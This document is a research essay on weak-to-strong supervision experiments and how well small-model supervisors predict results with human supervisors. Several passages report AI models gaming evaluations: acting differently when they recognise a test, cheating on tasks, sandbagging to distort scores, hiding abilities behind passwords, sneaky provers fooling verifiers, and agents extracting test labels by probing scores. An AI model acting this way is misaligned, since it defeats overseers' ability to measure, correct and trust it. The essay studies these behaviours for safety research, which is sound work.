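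Weak-to-strong experiments might not reveal this behavior, because the experimenter knows all the answers even though the weak supervisor doesn't. A student that recognized that it was in an experiment could answer every question well and reach a PGR near 1, then behave differently for people without an answer key.

A student that deliberately underperforms could also inflate PGR by lowering the strong ceiling. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling model 90%, PGR is 0.33. If the ceiling model deliberately scores only 75%, PGR doubles to 0.67, even though the weak labels have elicited no more of the student's ability.

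### How far current models depart from it

Developers now routinely measure evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Anthropic's system cards (the reports that accompany new models) from June 2026 describe this awareness as significant and not always put into words in Claude Mythos 5, and report that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced it significantly more often than Anthropic's earlier models. OpenAI reported more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also shows much more of it than its predecessors, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, but the evidence is mixed on how much this affects its behavior.

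Awareness matters here only if it changes what a model does. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to measure this using the model's internal features as well as its words. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a judge model found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card doesn't report whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

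One small experiment did find a large effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Anthropic models on a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a sentence at the start of the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single task. Fable 5.2 may also have taken the sentence as a hint that cheating was unwelcome, and an obedient model with no hidden motives would follow that hint too.

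*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a larger comparison by OpenAI researchers, found that all six models it studied did worse in safety tests than in similar situations from real use. One might expect the opposite from models that behave well when observed. On a test of whether models respect warnings, the difference was 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

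Telling models that they were being tested made no significant difference, but their beliefs about what the test measured mattered much more. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, compared with 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen also told models the right or wrong objective directly, which moved the results substantially in opposite directions, so the beliefs were at least partly a cause.

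Weak-to-strong experiments could underestimate or overestimate how well humans would supervise superhuman AI when their students have no awareness of oversight or motives of their own. A student that reasons about its supervisor's intentions might recognize a wrong label as a mistake and do better than a base model would. It might also misjudge what the supervisor wants, or judge it correctly and exploit the difference between what the supervisor wants and what the supervisor can check.

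A model's score is harder to interpret when the model looks for ways around the task. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human takes, that it completes with a 50% success rate. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup, and the estimate depended on how it counted the cheating attempts.

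| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | not given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. PGR would have the same problem if a student found the hidden answers, because the student's score would rise without any help from the weak labels.

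METR found the model's faults somewhat reassuring because they were fairly overt. If OpenAI could catch cheating and attempts to conceal misbehavior, it could probably also catch worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. But METR would worry more if a future model showed far fewer faults, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a similar concern in Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, which says that models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe and could deliberately underperform on them.

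These findings concern models trained well beyond pretraining, so they do not refute Burns and colleagues' assumption. A base model might still be indifferent, and developers could apply weak supervision to it before any other training. Cheating to finish a task also falls far short of having long-term goals. But a result from base models needs a separate argument before it applies to models like GPT-5.6 Sol, which may not be indifferent.

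### Giving a student something to hide

Experimenters can give a student part of what it lacks by training it to hide an ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) finetuned models to answer as well as they could when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by finetuning the models further without the password. Their main tasks were programming, mathematics, finding mistakes in code, and multiple-choice exam questions.

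On tasks with long answers, a single high-quality example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while the exam questions required a few hundred. This is somewhat reassuring about the strong ceiling, since it suggests that finetuning on correct answers can overcome at least this kind of concealment.

The team also trained locked models on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B. This is a form of weak-to-strong training in which Llama 7B is the supervisor and the locked model's performance with the password is the ceiling. The students outperformed Llama 7B but often remained far below the ceiling, however many of Llama 7B's answers they trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that these answers, mistakes included, may have been too hard for the students to imitate fully. If so, the recovery of the locked abilities depends on the same difficulty of imitation that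 may disappear when the supervisor is human.

A supervisor may be able to supply good answers to only some problems. In mathematics, training on 512 good solutions from one group of problems restored performance on the others, even when the groups differed in difficulty. Results on the exam questions varied by subject, and examples from a subject outside the locked material were not very effective.

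Greenblatt and colleagues also tried rewarding correct answers instead of providing examples. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and code criticism if the model's visible answers were good enough to begin with. On mathematics, a model imitating a very poor supervisor rarely produced a correct solution, so there was little to reward. The rewards were based on correct verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show how much ability training with a fallible judge would have recovered.

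A password-locked model responds to a word in the prompt. Unlike a strategic model, it has no estimate of who is checking and no goal that concealment would serve. Greenblatt and colleagues caution that hidden abilities in real models may be less prominent, and so harder to draw out, and may depend on context in more complicated ways. The difficulty of recovering an ability also depends on how the experimenter hides it. In a small artificial task, models that had the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that received it through finetuning.

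*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) recovered hidden abilities through training, but it also warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals that emerged in training or because of their reasoning about the situation. Researchers still use password-locked models despite these limits. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), for example, tests its method on one and on a variant designed to be harder to unlock.

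In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied whether a student goes wrong mainly where its supervisor can't tell. They used a weak model's labels to train students to recognize harmless responses, then repeated the training with a conflicting objective. In one version, an extra training term rewarded the student for harmful predictions whenever it leaned toward them. In another, the student also learned from 4,000 examples of helpful responses.

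Yang and colleagues looked at the items that the student got right without the conflict and wrong with it. Their "deception score" is the share of these items on which the strong model gave the right answer a confidence above 75% and the weak model didn't. If the conflict causes 50 new mistakes and 20 of them meet this condition, the score is 40%. They found such mistakes in almost all experiments, and the score rose with the capability gap between the models. Passing the supervision through an intermediate-sized model helped somewhat.

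"Deception" is a strong word for this result. The experimenters supplied the conflicting objective, and the student could get the same score without representing what its supervisor knew. A larger gap also means that more items are known only to the strong model. If 40% of all the items at risk were known only to the strong model, random mistakes would also produce a score of about 40%. The experiment still shows that a student can do worse where its supervisor wouldn't notice, without intending to deceive.

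A closer test would combine the two designs. Experimenters could train a student to answer well only on subjects its weak supervisor understands, then apply several weak-to-strong methods and calculate PGR separately for those subjects and the rest. A method that raised PGR only on the subjects the supervisor understands would be improving only the answers the supervisor can judge. The student would still be following a planted rule, but the rule would depend on what the supervisor knows instead of on a password.

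### Whether results from indifferent students still count

Ansh Radhakrishnan proposed assessing oversight methods under two assumptions. The shared sandwiching tests assume that the model isn't scheming to defeat its overseers. A second kind of test assumes that the model is scheming in whatever way would most damage the method. In these tests, one team prepares versions of the model that try to undermine the method, and another team has to show that the method still works with them.

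Radhakrishnan expected the second test to be too harsh on many weak-to-strong methods. Some of them examine a model's internal features, so the attacking team must be free to alter those features, which a scheming model probably couldn't do to the same extent. The test also gives no credit for learning how training generalizes, which is the purpose of weak-to-strong research. Radhakrishnan didn't see how anyone could become very confident that these methods work on scheming models, but did not consider this fatal. A more pessimistic comment appended to the post predicts that no weak-to-strong method can look good in such tests, while some scalable oversight methods will. It concludes that scalable oversight is the more reliable response to models that intentionally subvert supervision.

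The case for the original experiment is that flawed labels are a problem even for a student with no motives. The student still has to work out the intended task from the labels, and the experiment measures how well it does so when it isn't resisting. If a method leaves this student copying most of its supervisor's mistakes, the method is unlikely to work better on a student with a motive to deceive. It might work better on a cooperative student that reasons about what its supervisor meant, so a method that fails in the experiment won't necessarily fail with a student that has motives.

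Success with these students carries over less well to strategic ones. A strategic student may already know the intended task, in which case a method that makes the task easier to infer doesn't address the obstacle. Testing on difficult subjects where people can check the answers doesn't solve this either. As Radhakrishnan points out, a scheming model could probably tell those subjects from the ones that matter and behave well only on the ones people can check.

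Some test results can still transfer to real use once models recognize tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a comparison by Hsu and Arnesen in which models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. The tests were therefore useful for comparing models, even though they did not accurately predict how often each would succeed. Similarly, one can predict which of two methods is better without predicting the size of its effect. The evidence covers only six models and approximate matches between tests and real cases, and there is no sign that those models were coordinating their answers to hide anything. A model that was trying to look trustworthy could change the ranking as well.

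The claim that results from indifferent students have no bearing on strategic ones is therefore most convincing for the highest-stakes decision, whether to trust a model's answers when nobody can check them. Developers making that decision need evidence that the student isn't strategic, which a high PGR can't provide. Burns and colleagues planned to test the finished model separately by trying to provoke failures and by studying its internal workings. A model may recognize attempts to provoke failures as tests too, and OpenAI notes that models may easily identify an environment as artificial even if it seemed realistic to the previous generation.

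## Tests of small-model results against human supervisors

Researchers could test whether a small model is a good stand-in for a person by running the same experiment with both. Burns and colleagues proposed doing this with third-grade children as supervisors but left it to future work. No one appears to have published that experiment.

Child supervisors would provide a capability gap of the right size. Burns and colleagues compared the improvement they hoped for to going from third-grade supervisors to twelfth-grade students. Because children make human mistakes, the experiment would also show whether the structure of human errors changes the result. But a strong model's training data presumably contains far more text by adults than by children, which may make adults' mistakes easier for the model to copy. The data also includes adults' answers to most questions a child could attempt, so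 pretraining leakage would remain.

Adults could replace the children if experimenters limited the adults' time or tested them on unfamiliar topics. Time limits are easier to arrange but less realistic, because they cause some mistakes that another minute would fix, whereas a person overseeing a superhuman model might still be wrong after a week.

### What to hold fixed

A good comparison would change only the source of the labels.

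1. Experimenters choose questions with known answers that people often get wrong and that the strong model mostly gets right after finetuning on correct labels.
2. People label several thousand of these questions and state their confidence in each answer.
3. The experimenters train small models of several sizes on other questions and pick one that is as accurate as the people on the same items.
4. They train copies of one strong model on each set of labels, using every method they want to compare, and score the copies on the same test questions.

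In step 3, the experimenters should not match accuracy by adding random errors to a better model's labels. Burns and colleagues found that students filter out most random errors, so these labels would be less harmful than their accuracy suggests.

Matching matters because PGR depends on the supervisor's score as well as the student's. Suppose the people are 70% accurate, the small model is 60% accurate, the ceiling is 90%, and both students reach 80%. PGR is 0.5 with the people and 0.67 with the small model, although the students are equally good. If both supervisors are 70% accurate, any difference in PGR comes from the students, as in this invented example:

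| Method | Student of small model | PGR | Student of people | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain finetuning | 78% | 0.4 | 74% | 0.2 |
| Method A | 84% | 0.7 | 78% | 0.4 |
| Method B | 82% | 0.6 | 80% | 0.5 |

Here the results with the small-model supervisor correctly predict that every student will beat its human supervisor and that both methods will help. They wrongly predict that method A is better than method B, and every PGR is higher with the small model than with people. Such a comparison would therefore test separately whether the direction, ranking and size of the results carry over to human supervisors.

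The experimenters would need a large test set, because with 1,000 questions the standard error of the difference between two students is up to about 1.8 points, nearly as large as the gap between A and B. They should also compare more than two methods, because two supervisors would agree by chance on the ranking of two methods half the time, but on the full ranking of four methods only one time in 24.

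Some methods can't be part of the comparison, such as the one Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested, which needs the supervisor's internal features, which humans can't provide. Many others use the supervisor's probability for each label, so human supervisors have to state how confident they are.

### Two methods under small models and hurried people

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) comes closest to this design. Ye and colleagues studied the two stages developers usually use to turn a pretrained model into an assistant: supervised finetuning on example answers, then training on comparisons between pairs of the model's own answers, as in RLHF. For the second stage, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. A setting called β controls how strongly DPO keeps the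 model near its starting point.

In most of the experiments, a small model wrote the example answers and made the comparisons. The models had 2, 7 and 70 billion parameters. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries, and a mix of ordinary instructions and unsafe requests that the model should refuse. Students finetuned on the weak answers outperformed their supervisors but stayed well below the ceiling, as in the 2023 experiments. DPO then improved the students little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse.

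The team traced this to a tradeoff in setting β. When the comparisons were always right, a low β worked best because it let the student move far from what it had learned from the weak example answers. When the comparisons came from a small model, a low β led the student to exploit their mistakes. A high β prevented this but also kept the student from unlearning the mistakes in the example answers.

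Ye and colleagues' alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to repair the example answers instead. In each round, the team splits the examples in half and trains a model on each half. Each model then writes new answers for the half it hasn't seen, so it can't simply repeat memorized mistakes. The supervisor compares every new answer with the old one, and the team replaces up to 15% of the old answers with new ones the supervisor preferred. Finally, the team trains a fresh copy of the pretrained student on the revised set.

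The table shows accuracy on school mathematics when the 2-billion-parameter model supervised the 7-billion-parameter one. The second row shows results for a DPO variant designed for unreliable comparisons.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| cDPO | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| Label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

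The small model's comparisons did help. When the team replaced examples with new answers without using those comparisons, students got worse on every task.

The team then repeated the comparison with human supervisors. Online workers wrote answers to 1,000 instructions, spending one to two minutes on each without outside sources. The student was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. In each of two rounds, workers made 1,000 comparisons for DPO and another 1,000 for label refinement, spending 30 to 60 seconds on each. GPT-4o judged the students' answers against reference answers.

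Label refinement again performed best, with steady gains over both rounds. This time DPO also improved the student. With a low β, the student improved quickly and then leveled off, and with a high β it improved slowly. All scores were between about 40% and 50%, so the differences were modest.

The small models therefore predicted which method would do better, but not that DPO would help. Ye and colleagues point out that the human results look most like their simulations with unreliable example answers and reliable comparisons. The workers seem to have written poor answers but compared answers fairly well, whereas the small model did both poorly. Comparing two answers to an everyday instruction is apparently easy even for someone in a hurry.

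This explanation is plausible, but the two versions differed in several other ways. The closest small-model experiment was the one on instructions and unsafe requests.

| | Small-model supervisor | Human supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
| Example answers | About 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Unsafe requests | Included | Left out |
| Rounds | Six | Two |
| Most examples replaced per round | 15% | 10% |

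The team also did not match the accuracy of the labels. DPO may have worked better with people because their comparisons were more accurate, the student was larger, or the instructions were easier. Running a small-model supervisor with the 70-billion-parameter student on the same 1,000 instructions would help separate these explanations. The comparison covered only two methods, so the matching order could also be a coincidence.

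The workers were also capable of the task. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure may not reproduce the errors people make when a problem is beyond them, and suggest trying competition mathematics or harder programming. One worker, asked to explain "random forest", a machine-learning method, described an actual forest. Another worker later replaced this with the student's correct explanation, but the wrong answer might have stayed if nobody had known the term.

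A better test would be affordable. At the times the team set for each task, writing 1,000 answers and making 4,000 comparisons would take 50 to 100 hours in total, not counting rejected submissions and attention checks.

### Human and small-model preferences on the same pairs

Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, held more of the experiment fixed and varied only the labels. They used about 100,000 pairs of chatbot responses from AnthropicHH, in which crowd workers had chosen the more helpful and harmless response. A model with only 125 million parameters learned from the workers' choices on half of the pairs, then labeled the other half. Tao and Li used DPO to train one copy of each student model on the small model's labels and another on the workers' labels for the same pairs.

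No people judged the outcome. A separate reward model scored the students' responses, with higher scores meaning better responses.

| Student | Small-model labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 4.84 | 4.63 |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 5.59 | 5.39 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 6.65 | 6.19 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 6.91 | 6.69 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 7.90 | 7.19 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 8.52 | 8.20 |
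| Gemma, 7 billion | 7.49 | 7.28 |

Every student did slightly better with the small model's labels than with human labels, though individual differences may be due to chance. For the smallest student, the averages over five random splits of the data were 4.81 and 4.67, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14. GPT-4 compared the two kinds of student on 100 prompts and chose each about half the time. These results suggest that the two sources of labels worked about equally well.

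The small model had learned from about 50,000 of the workers' choices, which makes this result less surprising. A model trained on many workers' choices can average out their inconsistencies, much as a strong student averages out a supervisor's random errors. The size of the labeling model hardly mattered. Labels from models with 1.3 and 8 billion parameters gave scores of 4.78 and 4.91, while GPT-4, which had only a prompt, gave 4.52. The experiment shows that a small model can replace further labels from raters it has already learned from. It is much weaker evidence about a small model that learned from correct answers and makes its own kind of mistakes.

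Tao and Li's small model and human workers were similarly accurate when judged by a reward model, although the study did not set out to match their accuracy. The small model and the workers chose differently on 39.4% of pairs. The reward model scored the small model's choice higher on 44.3% of these, and presumably the workers' choice higher on most of the rest. By these scores, the workers' labels were more accurate by only about 39.4% × (55.7% − 44.3%) ≈ 4.5 percentage points.

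They also trained a student on the workers' labels with the choices reversed on a random 39.4% of pairs, so that these labels agreed with the workers exactly as often as the small model's did. This student scored 3.91, compared with 4.84 for the student trained on the small model's labels. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, random errors did the least harm. Here, though, many of the small model's disagreements with the workers were not errors by the reward model's standard, and most of the others concerned responses of similar quality, while the random reversals also affected pairs with a clear winner. In a matched comparison on preferences, experimenters should therefore match the seriousness of the mistakes as well as their number.

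Two experiments also show that PGR on preferences means little until researchers decide whose judgment is correct. In their reward-modeling experiment, Burns and colleagues treated human preferences as correct and usually found a PGR of about 0.1. Tao and Li treated human preferences as one more unreliable source and found that students of the small model did as well as students of people. If the students of people had served as the strong ceiling, PGR would have been about 1. The experiments used different models and tested different abilities, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

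The study's most useful evidence for ranking methods comes from a smaller experiment in which Tao and Li trained the 1.3-billion-parameter student with five values of β.

| β | Small-model labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.81 | 4.50 |
| 0.1 | 4.84 | 4.63 |
| 0.2 | 4.56 | 4.17 |
| 0.3 | 4.55 | 4.08 |
| 0.5 | 4.44 | 4.04 |

The five settings ranked in the same order with the small model's labels as with the human workers' labels, so a researcher who tuned β with the small model would also have picked the best value for human labels. The size of the effect differed more. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the score by 0.40 points with the small model's labels and by 0.59 with the workers'. In a separate test, supervised finetuning before DPO raised the score by 1.01 points with the small model's labels and by 0.86 with the workers'.

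These results come from one student and one dataset, and they compare five values of a single setting, which are much more alike than five training methods would be. The ranking of two methods is most likely to change when only one of them depends on how students copy mistakes. The study did not test the confidence loss, which is one method that depends on this.

### Text written for a model and read by people

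Two other studies compared small models and people as judges, without training a student on the labels of either.

In *Prover-verifier games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a smaller model, the verifier, could check. The verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The training rewarded the solution-writing model, or prover, in two roles: a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that it accepted. After several rounds of training, the team asked people with limited time to check the solutions.

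As training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. So text that the small model could check easily was also easier for people to check, and arguments that fooled the small model also fooled people. The second finding is a reason to take small-model experiments on deception seriously. The verifier kept learning from the sneaky prover's attempts, which probably ruled out the crude tricks that work on simpler automatic judges.

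In experiments by Khan and colleagues, debate raised people's accuracy from 60% to 88% and model judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%. Both gained 28 percentage points, but debate removed 70% of the people's errors and only 54% of the models'. The results with model judges therefore match the size of the effect on people when it is measured in points gained, but understate it when it is measured by the share of errors removed.

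The people in both studies could follow the material, so small models may stand in for humans better in these studies than on problems that people can't understand. More accurate judgments also don't guarantee a better student model, as was the case with assisted supervisors.

The 2026 study by Hakimi and colleagues trained small classifiers on both human labels and labels from GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 was much more capable than the classifiers. A weak-to-strong test could instead train a strong student on human judgments like those collected by Shi and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues.

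### From one set of models to another

Researchers can also check, without recruiting human supervisors, whether a method works with models other than those it was developed on. A method that fails this check might still work with human supervisors, but its success with the original models would be poor evidence that it does.

Burns and colleagues built such a check into their study. They scored their methods against correct answers many times during development, but held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until later. This tested the confidence loss on a larger student than those used to develop it. EleutherAI then tried the confidence loss, other loss functions and several probe-based methods on models from other developers. Only the confidence loss showed possible signs of a consistent benefit.

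The automated research by Wen and colleagues at Anthropic is the most striking case of a method that did well in one setting but not in another. On chat preferences, the agents achieved a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the hand-tuned methods. These results came from a single pair of Qwen models, with half a billion and four billion parameters. The agents' work cost about $18,000.

Some of the agents' successes on other tasks had nothing to do with supervision. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the right one. In programming, they grouped solutions by which model had written them, since some models were right more often than others, and ran the programs to see which ones worked. On chat preferences, they could try many random seeds and keep the best. They also recovered some test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether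 the score went up.

Testing on different data, the usual safeguard, didn't expose all of these shortcuts. Wen and colleagues had set aside harder mathematics and programming problems for this purpose, but the same patterns held in those problems too. They concluded that methods found this way need testing on entirely new datasets.

Shortcuts like these could also make a comparison with human supervisors falsely reassuring. A method that picks the most common answer would score the same whoever supplied the labels, so it would seem to transfer perfectly from small models to people. Experimenters could detect this by running each method a third time with shuffled labels, which contain no information about the right answers. If the student still does well, its score doesn't depend on what the supervisor's labels say about each question.

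In the production test with Claude Sonnet 4, the method that had scored 0.78 with the small models stopped working for a different reason. For each item, the method combines the strong model's own preference, measured before any training, with the weak label, which is weighted by an estimate of how often the supervisor errs on items of that kind.

Suppose the supervisor answers "no" to 30% of the questions where the right answer is yes, and to 80% of those where it is no. It labels an item "no", but the strong model gives yes a probability of 90%. The combined probability of yes is

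(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.77

so the method changes the label to yes. If the strong model gives yes only 55%, the combined probability is about 0.31, and the label stays "no".

On Anthropic's production data, Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak to change the labels usefully, and the half-point gain was within the noise. The team measured the preferences only by having the model choose A or B in a single token, without reasoning first, so the result doesn't show that the method fails with large models. It does show that the small-model experiment's PGR of 0.78 depended on a clear signal from the student, which was missing in production. The test changed both the student and the data, so it can't separate their effects. It also isn't evidence about human supervision, because the study doesn't identify who labeled the production data.

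The ranking of research directions may also change with scale. Wen and colleagues report that ideas based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed with their small models, but suspect that these ideas could work with more capable ones. A laboratory that chose its methods from the small-model results would have dropped them early.

Anthropic released the datasets, baseline methods and testing environment from this study, so a matched human test would be fairly easy to set up. Mathematics would be a better subject than chat preferences, because a solution is right or wrong regardless of what raters prefer. Labeling 5,000 solutions at a minute each would take people about 83 hours in total. Experimenters could then pick a small model that matches the people's accuracy on those solutions and train the same student model on each set of labels, using the four hand-tuned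 methods and the agents' best ones. They would first have to remove the pattern that makes the most common answer a good guess.
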